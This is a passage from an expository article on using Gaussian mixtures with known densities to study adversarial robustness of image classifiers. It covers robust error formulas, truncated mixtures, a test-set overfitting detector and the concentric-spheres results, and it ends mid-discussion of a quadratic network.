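# Gaussian mixtures as test data for adversarial robustness, and what they show about image classifiers

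## Adversarial examples and data whose density is known

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong, while its true label stays the same. In the most familiar case, an attacker changes the pixel values in a photograph of a dog by amounts too small for a person to notice, and an image classifier that had recognised the dog now outputs "cat". Researchers first studied the problem in spam filters and malware detectors, according to *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018). After Szegedy and colleagues described it in neural networks in 2014, others also found it in speech recognition and question answering.

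Recent classifiers are still vulnerable to adversarial examples. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, trained transformers (the type of neural network behind current language models) to tell apart pairs of object classes from Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs. The attacks altered 512 summary coordinates of each image rather than its pixels. Without adversarial training, the models classified 77.4% of unaltered images correctly but only 27.6% of attacked ones, when guessing would get about 50%. Adversarial training, in which a classifier learns from perturbed inputs chosen to maximise its loss, raised accuracy on attacked images to 52.8% but lowered it on unaltered images to 67.0%.

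No one can compute how close 52.8% is to the best possible classifier's score, because no one has a formula for how probable each photograph is. Researchers who want an exact answer generate artificial data from a known formula, most often two Gaussian clouds of points in many dimensions, one for each class. They disagree about how much of what they learn from this data applies to photographs, and the disagreement centers on details of the clouds.

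### Budgets, errors and the best classifier

An attacker adds a perturbation δ to an input x. The perturbation budget ε is the maximum size of δ, as measured by a chosen norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03 lets the attacker change every pixel value by up to 0.03. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared changes. A perturbation that moves all d coordinates by ε has ℓ2 length ε√d, which grows with d even though the ℓ∞ norm stays at ε. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 coordinates, so an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03 allows an ℓ2 length of up to about 11.6.

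The ordinary error of a classifier f is the probability that f(x) differs from the label y when x and y are drawn from the data distribution. The robust error is the probability that some perturbation δ within the budget makes f(x + δ) differ from y. Since δ = 0 is within the budget, robust error is never below ordinary error. Robust error uses the original input's label y even if the perturbed point would properly belong to the other class.

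The Bayes-optimal classifier has the lowest possible ordinary error. At every point, it multiplies each class's density by how common the class is and chooses the class with the larger product, so anyone who knows both quantities for each class can write the classifier down.

### The two-class Gaussian model

The usual artificial distribution has two classes, labelled +1 and −1. A fair coin picks y, and then x comes from a normal distribution centred at yμ with the same spread σ in every direction:

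x|y ~ N(yμ, σ²I)

Here μ is a vector of d numbers and I is the identity matrix, so the noise in each coordinate is independent of the rest. When the classes are equally common, the Bayes-optimal classifier is linear and outputs the sign of μ·x.

The errors of any linear classifier sign(w·x) follow in a few lines. The classifier is wrong when y(w·x) falls below zero. Multiplying x by its label folds the two clouds into one, because yx has distribution N(μ, σ²I) whichever class came up. So y(w·x) is a single normal variable with mean w·μ and standard deviation σ‖w‖₂. If Φ(t) stands for the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, then

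ordinary error = Φ(−w·μ / (σ‖w‖₂)).

Now bring in the attacker, who changes y(w·x) by y(w·δ) and wants that change as negative as possible. The most that w·δ can reach with a perturbation of size 1 is what mathematicians call the dual norm of w, written ‖w‖∗. Under an ℓ2 budget the attacker does best by pushing straight against w, and the dual norm is ‖w‖₂ itself. Under an ℓ∞ budget the best move shifts every coordinate by the full ε against the sign of its weight, and the dual norm is ‖w‖₁, the sum of the absolute weights. Either way the attacker takes the same amount, ε‖w‖∗, off the score of every point. The whole bell curve slides toward zero without changing shape:

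robust error = Φ(−(w·μ − ε‖w‖∗) / (σ‖w‖₂)).

Kumano proves the ℓ2 version for clouds of any elliptical shape, with the covariance matrix Σ in place of σ²I and √(wᵀΣw) as the denominator. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2020) derives the formula for a general norm.

### One signal, two dimensions

If there are 100 coordinates, each with mean 0.3 and σ = 1, the length of μ is 0.3 × √100 = 3. The best classifier weights all coordinates equally, and its ordinary error is Φ(−3), or 0.13%.

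With every weight set to 1, w·μ is 30, ‖w‖₁ is 100 and ‖w‖₂ is 10. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 can subtract 0.1 × 100 = 10 from the 30, leaving 20, so the error is Φ(−20/10) = Φ(−2), or 2.3%. A budget of 0.3 removes all 30, and the error rises to Φ(0), or 50%.

Spreading the same signal over 10,000 coordinates, with mean 0.03 each, keeps the length of μ at 0.03 × √10,000 = 3 and the ordinary error at 0.13%. But an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03, a tenth of what the attacker needed before, is now enough to raise the robust error to 50%. A budget of 0.1 makes the classifier wrong on practically every point. A rule that always outputs +1 would do better, since its robust error is exactly 50%.

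An ℓ2 budget of 1 has the same effect in both cases. It reduces the distance from 3 to 2, which gives an error of 2.3%. The extra coordinates help only the ℓ∞ attacker, who can change each one slightly so that the changes add up.

No classifier, linear or not, can get below the 50% error. *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (Dan, Wei and Ravikumar, 2020) starts from the observation that an attacker can move a whole class by one fixed vector. If that vector is within the budget, a classifier's robust error on the original data can't be lower than its ordinary error on the shifted data. In the 100-coordinate case, a budget of 0.3 lets the attacker move both means to zero. The two classes then have the same distribution, so every classifier, including a deep network, is wrong half the time. With a budget of 0.1, the attacker can shrink each coordinate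 of μ to 0.2, which leaves a μ of length 2 and a best possible error of 2.3%. The equal-weights classifier already achieves that error.

In this example, the same classifier is best with and without an attacker. Dobriban and colleagues show that for an ℓ2 attacker this holds whenever the two classes are equally common, but fails when one is rarer. In their illustration, μ has length 1, the positive class makes up 20% of the data and the attacker's budget is 0.5. The threshold with the lowest ordinary error is then 0.69 along μ, and the most robust threshold is 1.39. By their formulas, moving from the first threshold to the second cuts robust error from 20.8% to 18.6% but raises ordinary error from 11.2% to 13.7%, a trade-off that more data or computing cannot remove.

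The best ordinary and robust classifiers also differ when coordinates are unequal. Against an ℓ∞ attacker, the best linear classifier reduces every coordinate of μ by ε and gives zero weight to any coordinate whose mean is smaller than ε, because the attacker can cancel it. Against an ℓ2 attacker, Kumano considers noise that differs between coordinates. The ordinary optimum divides each mean by its variance, so a coordinate with a small mean can get a large weight if its variance is very small. The robust optimum first adds a constant to every variance, and this constant grows with the attacker's budget. This shifts influence from coordinates with small means and very small variances to those with large means.

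### Where the points lie

When the dimension d is large, nearly all points from a Gaussian class lie in a thin shell around the class mean, at a distance close to σ√d, rather than filling a blob as they do in two dimensions. A point's squared distance from the mean is the sum of d squared noise terms, each with average σ², so its expected value is dσ². The terms are independent, so their fluctuations largely cancel and the squared distance is usually close to that value.

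Points drawn from a high-dimensional Gaussian lie far from the centre, even though the density is highest there, because the region near the centre has almost no volume. In d dimensions, the volume at distance r grows like r to the power d − 1, while the density (for σ = 1) falls like exp(−r²/2), and their product is largest at r = √(d − 1). Vershynin's *High-Dimensional Probability* (2025) gives a general theorem, restated in *Thin shell phenomenon* (2025), that for independent coordinates with light tails, the length stays within a constant of √d, and the constant does not grow with d. For Gaussian noise, about 95% of points are within 1.4 of √d, which is roughly 8.6 to 11.4 for 100 coordinates and 98.6 to 101.4 for 10,000.

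Two independent draws from one cloud are also a nearly fixed distance apart, about √(2d), as the lecture notes *Gaussian Annulus Theorem* derive. In the 10,000-coordinate example, the typical distance is 141.4 for two draws from the same class and 141.5 for two draws from opposite classes. The distance between two points therefore barely depends on whether they share a class, but a classifier that sums all the coordinates is still right 99.87% of the time.

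The average point lies about 100 from its class mean but only 3 from the decision boundary. A random perturbation of length 3 typically changes the distance to the boundary by about 0.03, because it is spread over 10,000 directions and only one of them affects that distance. A perturbation of the same length aimed directly at the boundary covers the full 3. *Understanding and Quantifying Adversarial Examples Existence in Linear Classification* (Shi and Ding, 2019) argues that any perturbation shorter than the noise, meaning some fraction of σ√d, is generally hard to detect, so a robust classifier should withstand it. By this argument, robustness requires ‖μ‖/σ to grow in proportion to √d, while good ordinary accuracy requires a ratio of only about 3 in any dimension.

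### Perturbations that change the class

Not all of these successes should be called adversarial examples. In the 100-coordinate case, when the attacker moves a typical positive point by 0.3 in every coordinate, the point lands midway between the classes, where both labels are equally likely and even a perfect classifier could only guess.

Shi and Ding illustrate this by treating 361 coordinates as a 19 × 19 grey image. The centre cell is white for one class and black for the other, and every other cell is noise. A random perturbation of length 5.7 is barely visible, but one of the same length aimed at the centre cell changes its shade, and a person would change their answer along with the classifier. Shi and Ding therefore propose a second limit, on movement along μ, and call adversarial examples "strong" only if they respect both limits.

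In the Gaussian model, one can check whether a perturbation changes a point's likely class or only the classifier's output, because the log-odds that a point x belongs to the positive class are 2μ·x/σ². Suppose σ = 1 and training has produced a weight vector w that points somewhat away from μ, so that w·μ/‖w‖₂ is 2 instead of its maximum of 3. The classifier's ordinary error is only 2.3%, but an attack with an ℓ2 budget of 2 raises its error to 50%, compared with 15.9% for the best classifier under the same attack. The attack moves points along w, which shifts them only 1.3 along μ. After this shift, the odds that a typical point still belongs to its original class are about 22,000 to 1, so the attack has found adversarial examples in the full sense, and the fault lies with the classifier rather than the data.

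### Truncation and the margin

The classes in the plain Gaussian model overlap, so any point could have come from either one and has no definite true label. In the example, 0.13% of the points lie on the wrong side of the best boundary even without an attack. Researchers who want a definite label for every point remove the overlap.

In the running example, the class centres sit at +3 and −3 along μ. Discarding every positive draw whose position along μ is below 0.5, and every negative draw above −0.5, gives a truncated Gaussian mixture with a margin, a gap of width 1 that contains no data. The density is still easy to write down. Each class's density is zero in the removed part, and elsewhere it is the old density divided by 0.9938, the fraction of draws that survive. The sign of the position along μ now gives the correct label for every data point, and it also defines a label for points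 that would never be drawn. An ℓ2 perturbation of up to 0.5 cannot carry a data point across the true boundary. The best classifier therefore has zero ordinary error and zero robust error up to that budget, so any failure that an attack finds there is an avoidable error of the classifier under test. Without the cut, even the best classifier would have 0.62% robust error at the same budget.

Most work on images assumes a margin of this kind. *Detecting Overfitting via Adversarial Examples* (Werpachowski, György and Szepesvári, 2019) points out that the usual assumption, that a slightly perturbed image keeps its label, is a margin condition on the distribution. The paper's synthetic test uses a truncated mixture in 500 dimensions, where the condition holds by construction.

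A wider gap requires cutting away more of the distribution. Dobriban and colleagues do not truncate, arguing that Gaussian classes are not separated and that forcing them apart would lead to a large test error. In the example, protecting every label against an ℓ2 budget of 1 requires discarding 2.3% of the draws, which seems harmless. Protecting against a budget of 3 requires discarding half, and what remains of each class is half a bell curve with its peak at the edge of the gap. Whether a truncated mixture still behaves like a Gaussian one depends on the ratio of the gap to σ.

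### What the formula supplies

A researcher who has a formula for the density can draw unlimited fresh samples. Kumano tested each synthetic model on 40,000 new tasks with 200 points each. A collection of photographs has one fixed test set, which researchers reuse for years. Werpachowski and colleagues note that a second set from the same distribution is usually unavailable, and that newly gathered substitutes often differ from the original in ways that are hard to identify. With unlimited samples, researchers can also vary the number of training points freely, which is how Schmidt and colleagues could prove that robust learning may need far more data than ordinary learning.

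The formula also gives the exact best classifier, so Kumano could compute the lowest robust error attainable on the synthetic tasks. Kumano reported that a ten-layer model with adversarial training essentially reached this minimum. No such minimum is known for Tiny ImageNet, so the 52.8% result there cannot be compared with one.

When data come from a known Gaussian mixture, every point, including a perturbed one, has a true label or at least a computable probability for each label. With photographs, researchers keep the perturbation small and assume that it doesn't change the label.

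One can compute the density of a Gaussian mixture at any point. This matters when testing a classifier on points that do not come from the original distribution, such as perturbed points. To recover the error on the original data, one must multiply each mistake by an importance weight, the ratio of the point's density under the original distribution to its density under the new one. Werpachowski and colleagues could calculate these weights for their synthetic data because they had specified its density.

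Even when the density is known, finding the worst perturbation for a deep network requires a search, whereas for a linear classifier there is a formula. The search typically uses projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly steps in the direction that raises the loss and returns to the allowed set. This search can fail to find an adversarial example that exists, with Gaussian data as with photographs.

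Knowing the density does not directly give the most robust classifier, because the best label at one point depends on the labels assigned nearby. Dobriban and colleagues give an example with three classes in a row, where the middle class makes up 30% of the data and the outer two 35% each. The middle label is the most probable one at the centre of the middle class, but a classifier that never assigns it can have lower robust error than one that does, because an attacker can push points out of a narrow middle region on either side. They conjecture the form of the most robust classifier for three classes in a line, but prove it only in special cases.

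## The case for testing evaluation methods on a known density

When an attack finds no adversarial example, either the classifier is robust or the attack is too weak. With photographs, researchers usually can't tell which, because they don't know whether an adversarial example exists. Every method of measuring a classifier has this problem when the correct result is unknown. The case for Gaussian test data is that researchers should first test a method on data for which they can compute the correct result, and use it on photographs only if it passes.

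Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, found that 11 of 13 published defences (methods meant to make a network robust) had been evaluated without such a check, using attacks too weak to pass it. They modified each defended network so that an adversarial example was certain to exist, then ran the attack from the defence's original evaluation. In the basic version of the check, they kept every layer except the last. Around each test image they sampled some points well within the attacker's budget and others exactly at its limit, and trained a new last layer to tell the two groups apart. They skipped any image for which the new layer made a mistake, so for the rest, every point at the limit was an adversarial example. Later attacks had already broken nine of the 11 defences, and stronger attacks broke the other two.

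To test an attack, researchers need a known answer but not a known density. They can plant adversarial examples in a real network, which avoids the question of whether artificial data resemble photographs. An error rate is harder to check because it is an average over all the inputs that could occur, so a researcher can know it exactly only by knowing how probable those inputs are.

Statisticians have long tested their methods on simulated data. In *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods*, Morris, White and Crowther (2019) point out that someone who generates the data knows the truth and can therefore measure a method's bias. They found simulations in 199 of 264 research articles in one volume of *Statistics in Medicine*. *Simulation Studies for Methodological Research in Psychology* compares a simulation to a controlled experiment, and a benchmark on real data to a case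 study.

Lotterhos, Moore and Stapleton (2018) argue in *Analysis validation has been neglected in the Age of Reproducibility* that biologists should "test the tests" in the same way. But they warn that investigators often simulate data from exactly the distribution their own method assumes, which favours that method, so they ask for simulations that do not match the assumptions of any particular method.

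A known density can also help evaluate real networks. In *SynBench*, Ko, Mohapatra and colleagues (2022) draw points from two Gaussian classes, for which they can compute the best possible trade-off between accuracy and robustness. They pass the points through an image model pretrained on a large dataset, compute the same trade-off for its outputs, and score the model by comparing the two. The scores agreed well with how several image models performed on real tasks. For example, one model's score rose after further training on the ImageNet-1k photographs, and so did its accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. However, the computed optimum is exact only for the raw points. For the outputs, they assume that the network turns each Gaussian class into another Gaussian, which it need not do.

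### Test sets that everyone reuses

Werpachowski and colleagues made the most detailed use of a known density to check an evaluation method. Their method is meant to detect overfitting to a test set. A classifier may do well on a much-reused test set partly because of peculiarities of those images. Its true error, meaning its error on fresh images from the same distribution, is then higher than its test error.

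The method attacks the classifier on the test points and computes a second estimate of the true error from the attacked points, so it needs no new images. If nobody used the test set to build or choose the classifier, both estimates are right on average and should roughly agree. A large disagreement is therefore evidence that the classifier depends on the test set.

Werpachowski and colleagues expect a disagreement when the classifier has overfitted, because the attack looks for mistakes and creates points that played no part in training. They also expect an overfitted classifier in many dimensions to misclassify some points very close to its decision boundary, where a well-designed attack can find them. No theorem guarantees a disagreement, so they used the Gaussian data to investigate whether one occurs often enough to be useful.

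### Conditions on the attack

In this method, an attack is a rule g that maps each input x to a new input g(x). The rule must preserve the true label and leave unchanged every point that the classifier already gets wrong. In the version for images, it must also satisfy ρ(g(x)) = ρ(x), where ρ is the density of the data. The Gaussian experiments do not require this condition, because ρ is known at both points.

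Most published attacks already leave misclassified points alone, since moving them gains nothing. Here this condition also limits the size of the importance weights.

### The importance weight

An attack makes mistakes more common than they are in the original data, so the raw error on attacked points is higher than the true error. Suppose there are 16 equally likely points and the classifier gets one of them wrong, a true error of 1/16. The attack moves two correctly classified points onto the misclassified one, which raises the error to 3/16. Multiplying each mistake there by the importance weight, 1/16 divided by 3/16, or 1/3, brings the error back to 1/16. This attack satisfies the equal-density condition, since all 16 points are equally likely, yet the weight is not 1.

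For the Gaussian data, Werpachowski and colleagues use linear classifiers of the form sign(w·x + b). The attack moves each correctly classified point a distance ε directly against its label:

x′ = x − εy w/‖w‖₂

If the move would change the true label, the point stays where it is. A misclassified point at x′ can then have only two origins. Either it was there from the start, or the attack moved it there from x. The density at x′ after the attack is therefore ρ(x′) + ρ(x), and the weight is

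h = ρ(x′) / (ρ(x′) + ρ(x)).

If x′ lies more than ε beyond the classifier's boundary, no correctly classified point can reach it, and its weight is 1.

The two origins together contribute (ρ(x′) + ρ(x)) × h = ρ(x′) to the weighted error, which is what x′ contributed to the ordinary error before the attack. The same is true at every misclassified location, so the weighted error is an unbiased estimate of the true error, provided that the classifier is independent of the test points.

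The weighted estimate also has no larger variance than the ordinary test error. The attack leaves existing mistakes in place, so no location where the classifier errs can lose probability, and h is never above 1. Since h² is therefore at most h, the average squared contribution of a point is at most the true error R. The variance per point is then at most R − R², the same as for the ordinary test error. Suppose R is 10% and the attack doubles the raw error to 20%, with every mistake weighted at a half. The variance per point falls from 0.09 to 0.04, as if the test set had more than doubled in size.

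Importance weights are often much less well behaved. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) prove in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that the required sample grows roughly as the exponential of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. The experiments below use Gaussian noise with σ = √500. If an attack moved every point by 100 in the same direction, the divergence would be 100²/(2 × 500) = 10, and an accurate estimate would need about e¹⁰, or 22,000, points. Leaving the mistakes in place avoids this requirement for any ε.

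### Comparing the estimates point by point

Werpachowski and colleagues compare the two estimates at each test point, which gives a more sensitive test than the simplest one, checking whether the estimates' confidence intervals overlap. For point i, Tᵢ is the weighted loss after the attack minus the ordinary loss before it. If the classifier is right both times, Tᵢ is zero. If the attack creates a mistake, Tᵢ is the weight h. If the classifier was already wrong, the attack leaves the point unchanged and Tᵢ is h − 1, which is zero or negative. For a classifier that is independent of the test set, the positive and negative terms cancel on average.

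They conclude that the classifier depends on the test set if the average of Tᵢ over the m test points is further from zero than

B = √(2s² ln(3/δ)/m) + 6 ln(3/δ)/m,

where s² is the variance of the Tᵢ in the sample and δ is the acceptable probability of a false alarm. The formula comes from the empirical Bernstein bound, which holds for any distribution of values in a fixed range. With 1,000 test points, a variance of 0.25 and δ = 5%, the threshold is 7.0 percentage points. With 10,000 points it is 1.7. Solving for the δ at which the threshold equals the observed average gives a p-value, capped at 1.

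Overfitting disrupts this cancellation. A classifier that has memorised some of the test points makes no mistakes on them before the attack, so they contribute no negative terms. Any mistakes the attack creates among them raise the average.

### The truncated mixture and two experiments

The data have 500 coordinates and two equally common classes. Each class starts as a Gaussian with standard deviation σ = √500, about 22.4, in every coordinate. The means are +1 and −1 in the first coordinate and zero in all others. Werpachowski and colleagues then keep only the positive points whose first coordinate is above 0.025 and the negative points whose first coordinate is below −0.025, which leaves a gap 0.05 wide between the classes. The true label is the sign of the first coordinate, and the other 499 coordinates are noise.

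In the clean experiment, they trained a linear classifier on 500 points until its loss was zero to numerical precision, then tested it on 10,000 independent points. A linear classifier with 500 weights and an offset can fit any labelling of 500 points in general position, so the perfect fit to the training data was unsurprising. The test points were not used in training, so the correct verdict was "independent".

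In the contaminated experiment, the classifier was trained on half of the 1,000 test points, so the correct verdict was "dependent". A penalty of 10⁴w₁² on the first weight also made the classifier almost ignore the only informative coordinate. It still reached 100% accuracy on its training points, but only by memorising noise, and its true error was about 50%. Its test error must have been near 25%, because it was right on the 500 memorised points and no better than chance on the other 500.

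Werpachowski and colleagues used attacks with ε from 0.01 to 100 in both experiments and repeated each experiment 100 times with new data and newly trained classifiers. In the clean experiment, the raw error after the attack varied widely with ε, while the weighted estimate stayed essentially constant and close to the true error. The average p-value was close to 1, and a few runs had p-values as low as 0.5. An exactly calibrated test would spread p-values evenly between 0 and 1, so this test is very cautious. Its false alarm rate is below δ, but it also misses some overfitting that a sharper threshold would catch.

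In the contaminated experiment, the test reliably detected the overfitting for ε between 10 and 50, with confidence close to 100%. In one run, the confidence intervals of the two estimates overlapped at ε = 10 and ε = 75, so the simpler test failed, but the pairwise test, which compares points individually, still rejected independence at the 95% level.

Even when the method detected overfitting, its weighted estimate fell between the test error and the true error of about 50%. A researcher who gets a "dependent" verdict therefore knows that the test error is unreliable, but not what the true error is.

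### Why detection stops at both ends

The overfitted classifier does not use the first coordinate, so the attack on it moves points only through noise, and the weight depends only on their position along w. That position has a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance 500. Suppose the classifier's boundary is at zero, ε is 10, and the attack moves a correctly classified point from +2 to −8. The ratio of the new density to the old one is exp(−(64 − 4)/1,000), or 0.94. The weight is 0.94/1.94, or about 0.49, so the new mistake counts about half as much as an ordinary one.

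At ε = 100, a point might move from +10 to −90, more than four standard deviations from the centre. The density ratio is then exp(−8) and the weight is about 0.0003. The attack has created a mistake where data almost never occur, so it adds almost nothing to the estimate. Nearly all existing mistakes keep a weight close to 1, because the points that the attack could move onto them would have to start equally far from the centre. Both kinds of Tᵢ are therefore close to zero, and the test fails even though the attack succeeds on almost every correctly classified point.

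Small perturbations fail for the simpler reason that they create few mistakes. At ε = 1, about 3.6% of correctly classified fresh points lie close enough to the classifier's boundary to cross it. Even if the memorised half of the test set were equally close, the crossings would raise the average Tᵢ by about 0.9 percentage points. With 1,000 test points and δ = 5%, the second term of the threshold alone is 2.5 points.

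At ε = 6 the test sometimes works. Werpachowski and colleagues report an average p-value of 0.60 for single classifiers. They also averaged each Tᵢ over many classifiers trained in the same way, which reduces the noise from training. With all 100 classifiers the p-value fell to 0.12, still above the usual 5% threshold for rejection.

The useful range of ε thus depends on the spread of the data, which the experimenters chose, and on how far the memorised points are from the boundary after training. Someone testing a new kind of data would have to find this range again. If the density is known, they can run the experiment at many values of ε and compare the results with the truth.

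### What the gap protects

The truncation changes the data much more than one would expect from the narrow gap. The original class means are only 2 apart, while the standard deviation is 22.4, so the two Gaussians almost coincide. Before the cut, even the best classifier would be wrong 48% of the time. Cutting each class at the gap removes 48% of its draws. The remaining data is close to a single Gaussian cut in half, with a different label on each side. The truncation raises the average first coordinate of a positive point from 1 to about 18.

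Points are also densest next to the slice. About 34% lie within 10 of the true boundary and about 97% within 50, and the test works for perturbation budgets between those two distances. The gap guarantees that labels stay the same only for perturbations of up to 0.025. The useful budgets are 400 to 2,000 times larger, but still small compared with the typical distance of a point from the centre, about 500.

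A check in the attack, rather than the margin, therefore protects the labels. Before every move, the attack applies the true labelling rule and cancels the move if the label would change. In the contaminated experiment, the direction of the attack also helps, because the penalty on w₁ turns the classifier's boundary almost perpendicular to the true one. The attack therefore moves points parallel to the true boundary and hardly ever across it.

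The number of labels a perturbation changes depends heavily on its direction. A perturbation of length 10 aimed straight at the true boundary would change the label of 34% of the points. In a random direction, a perturbation of the same length would typically shift the first coordinate by only about 0.45 and change fewer than 1% of the labels. In the clean experiment, where the classifier does use the first coordinate, large perturbations increasingly reached the true boundary, so the attack cancelled more and more of its moves and the raw error fell back toward the ordinary test error.

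There is no known labelling rule for photographs, so the method has to rely on the margin assumption. Werpachowski and colleagues acknowledge that if data do lie near the true boundary, the resulting bias can be proportional to the share of data within ε of it. The Gaussian experiments do not test this assumption, though a simple variant could have. The attack would have moved points and assumed that each kept its original label, as image researchers must. Comparing the resulting error estimate with the true error would have shown how much bias this causes as the margin narrows.

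### How much overfitting the test needs

The weighted estimate is provably unbiased, so the clean experiment mainly confirms that the algebra and the code are correct. Morris and colleagues list this among the legitimate uses of simulation. The contaminated experiment is more informative, because no theorem establishes how often the test will detect overfitting. But it covers only one case, an extreme one in which the classifier has memorised half the test set and otherwise does no better than chance.

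With 1,000 test points, each memorised point that the attack turns into a mistake adds h/1,000 to the average Tᵢ, while the other points add nothing on average. At a typical weight of h = 1/2, it takes about 50 such points to reach the 2.5 percentage points required by the second term of the threshold alone at δ = 5%. The contaminated experiment supplied 500 memorised points, so it provides little evidence about a classifier that has memorised 20, or one that has memorised none but owes its place to a lucky score.

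Lucky scores are a more realistic concern than memorised test data. *Measuring Overfitting in Convolutional Neural Networks using Adversarial Perturbations and Label Noise* (Pavlitskaya, Oswald and Zöllner, 2022) distinguishes memorising training data from overfitting to a test set through repeated use. The contaminated experiment produces the first kind of overfitting and uses the memorised points as test data. Researchers who reuse a benchmark usually try several versions of a classifier and keep the one with the best test score, rather than training on the test images.

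Choosing a model's settings on the test set seems to have a small effect. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models on five image and language benchmarks. In each run they trained 30 versions with different settings, such as the learning rate, and compared the version that did best on the test set with the one that did best on separate validation data. On CIFAR-10 the two were equally accurate on the test set in 48.3% of runs, nearly always because they were the same version. The average advantage from choosing on the test set was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs in 20 of the 24 combinations of benchmark and architecture they report for CIFAR-10, a simplified digit benchmark and one language task.

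Fregonara and colleagues also trained models directly on the test data to find out how large the effect could be. Accuracy rose to between 98.9% and 100%. The contaminated experiment is much closer to this upper limit than to the selection of settings. It shows that the test of Werpachowski and colleagues can detect gross contamination of a test set, which is useful because contamination does happen, but it doesn't show that the test can detect the slow overfitting from shared benchmarks that it was designed to find.

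A known density makes the missing experiments easy to run. Experimenters could lower the share of memorised points from 50% to 1% and use weaker penalties on the first coordinate. Instead of training on test points, they could generate hundreds of classifiers and keep the one with the best test score. They would know the true error each time, and could plot how often the test detects a given amount of overfitting. Morris and colleagues distinguish simulations that show a method can work from those that try to find where it fails. Varying ε showed where the method fails for one overfitted classifier, but nobody varied the overfitting.

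### From the Gaussian attack to the image attack

Werpachowski and colleagues used a different attack on photographs from the one in the Gaussian experiments. Pavlitskaya and colleagues point out that the gradient attack gave impressive results on artificial data but was unusable on images, because no one could calculate how much it shifted their distribution. For images, Werpachowski and colleagues instead shifted the frame by a few pixels and relied on the equal-density condition to get the weights. With that attack they found no sign of overfitting to the ImageNet test set. A conference reviewer of their paper thought the work somewhat premature without more compelling attacks than image shifts.

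The Gaussian experiments therefore leave another assumption untested, the equal-density condition. If it held exactly and only one point could reach each mistake, every new mistake would have a weight of one half. In the contaminated experiment at ε = 10, that is close to the exact weight of 0.49 for the move from +2 to −8. At ε = 50, the weights of new mistakes range from 0.08 to 0.92, depending on where the points start. A researcher could easily have run the Gaussian test with both equal-density and exact weights to measure the error from the approximation. By the standard of Lotterhos and colleagues, the experiments are too favourable to the method, because the labels and the weights are exactly right by design.

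In an early version of their paper, Werpachowski and colleagues also used the Gaussian results to interpret their results on photographs. Their tests of CIFAR-10 classifiers gave p-values scattered between 0 and 1. The scatter looked like that of the contaminated Gaussian experiment at ε = 6, where they knew that the classifier had overfitted and that the attack was slightly too weak to prove it. They took the resemblance as further evidence of overfitting on CIFAR-10. But the spread of p-values depends on the number of test points, the strength of the attack and the amount of overfitting, and the two experiments differed in all three. Pavlitskaya and colleagues note that the final version of the paper omits the claim that the classifiers had overfitted to CIFAR-10.

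## The case that the data set the limits of robustness

When the density is known, researchers can prove that every classifier must be weak in some way on that data, instead of only testing particular networks. The 100-coordinate example gave one such proof, but its budget was large enough to erase the difference between the classes. The results below are more troubling because most apply to smaller budgets that leave a difference. They limit how robust a classifier can be given its error rate, the amount of training data or its ordinary accuracy. If photographs resemble the artificial data in the relevant ways, a better network design cannot get around these limits.

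### Errors on two concentric spheres

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions. The inner sphere, with radius 1, is one class, and the outer sphere, with radius 1.3, is the other. They generated each point by drawing from a standard Gaussian and rescaling the result to length 1 or 1.3, which makes every position on the sphere equally likely. The data therefore closely resemble Gaussian clouds, whose points already lie in a thin shell.

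A simple classifier that compares the length of the input with 1.15 makes no errors, and no ℓ2 perturbation shorter than 0.15 can change its output.

The theorem concerns classifiers that do make errors. Let E be the set of points on the inner sphere that a classifier gets wrong, μ(E) the share of the sphere it covers, and d(E) the average distance from a random point on the sphere to the nearest point in E. In n dimensions, d(E) can be at most about

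Φ⁻¹(1 − μ(E)) / √n,

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal probability Φ. An error rate of 1% gives 2.33/√500, or about 0.10. By comparison, when Gilmer and colleagues drew 10,000 random points on the inner sphere, the closest two were 1.25 apart.

The proof uses an isoperimetric inequality. It shows that errors covering a given share of a sphere are farthest from the average point when they form a cap, the part of the surface beyond a flat cut. On a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions, any single coordinate of a random point is approximately normal with a standard deviation of 1/√500, or 0.045. A cap covering 1% of the surface begins 2.33 standard deviations from the centre, at 0.104. The typical point is near zero in that direction, so it is only about 0.1 from the cap. On a circle, by contrast, an arc covering 1% of the circumference is about a quarter turn from the average point.

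Lowering the error rate increases this distance very slowly. Doubling it from 0.104 to 0.208 requires cutting the error rate from 1% to about 1.6 in a million.

The same argument works for a Gaussian cloud, with the region beyond a flat boundary replacing the cap. The best classifier in the 100-coordinate example has an error rate of 0.13% and a boundary 3 standard deviations from the class mean. No classifier with that error rate can keep its errors farther away on average.

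### What the networks did

Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks on the spheres, using three architectures and training sets that ranged from 1,000 points to an unlimited supply. They searched for errors with PGD, rescaling the point to its original length after each step so that it stayed on its sphere and kept its true label. Whenever the error rate was high enough to measure, the average distance to the nearest error was close to the theoretical maximum. This held for both a network with eight hidden layers and 29 million parameters and much simpler ones.

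One network with two hidden layers was trained on 50 million points and then made no errors on 20 million new ones, half from each sphere. The attack still found errors on the inner sphere, at an average distance of 0.18. Random testing had missed them because they cover so little of its surface.

The theorem does not fully explain this result. By the formula, errors must lie within 0.18 of the average point only if the error rate is at least about 3 in 100,000. At that rate, the network would have misclassified roughly 300 of the 10 million test points from the inner sphere, but it misclassified none of them. Its errors were therefore closer than its error rate required, which suggests that the shape of the boundary it had learned was partly responsible.

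Gilmer and colleagues could inspect such a boundary directly in a simpler network, whose hidden units square their inputs. After a rotation of the coordinates, this network compares a weighted sum of squares, α₁z₁² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀², with 1. It classifies every point correctly if every coefficient α lies between 1/1.3², or about 0.59, and 1. A coefficient above 1 causes an error where its axis meets the inner sphere, and a coefficient below 0.59 causes one where its axis meets the outer sphere.

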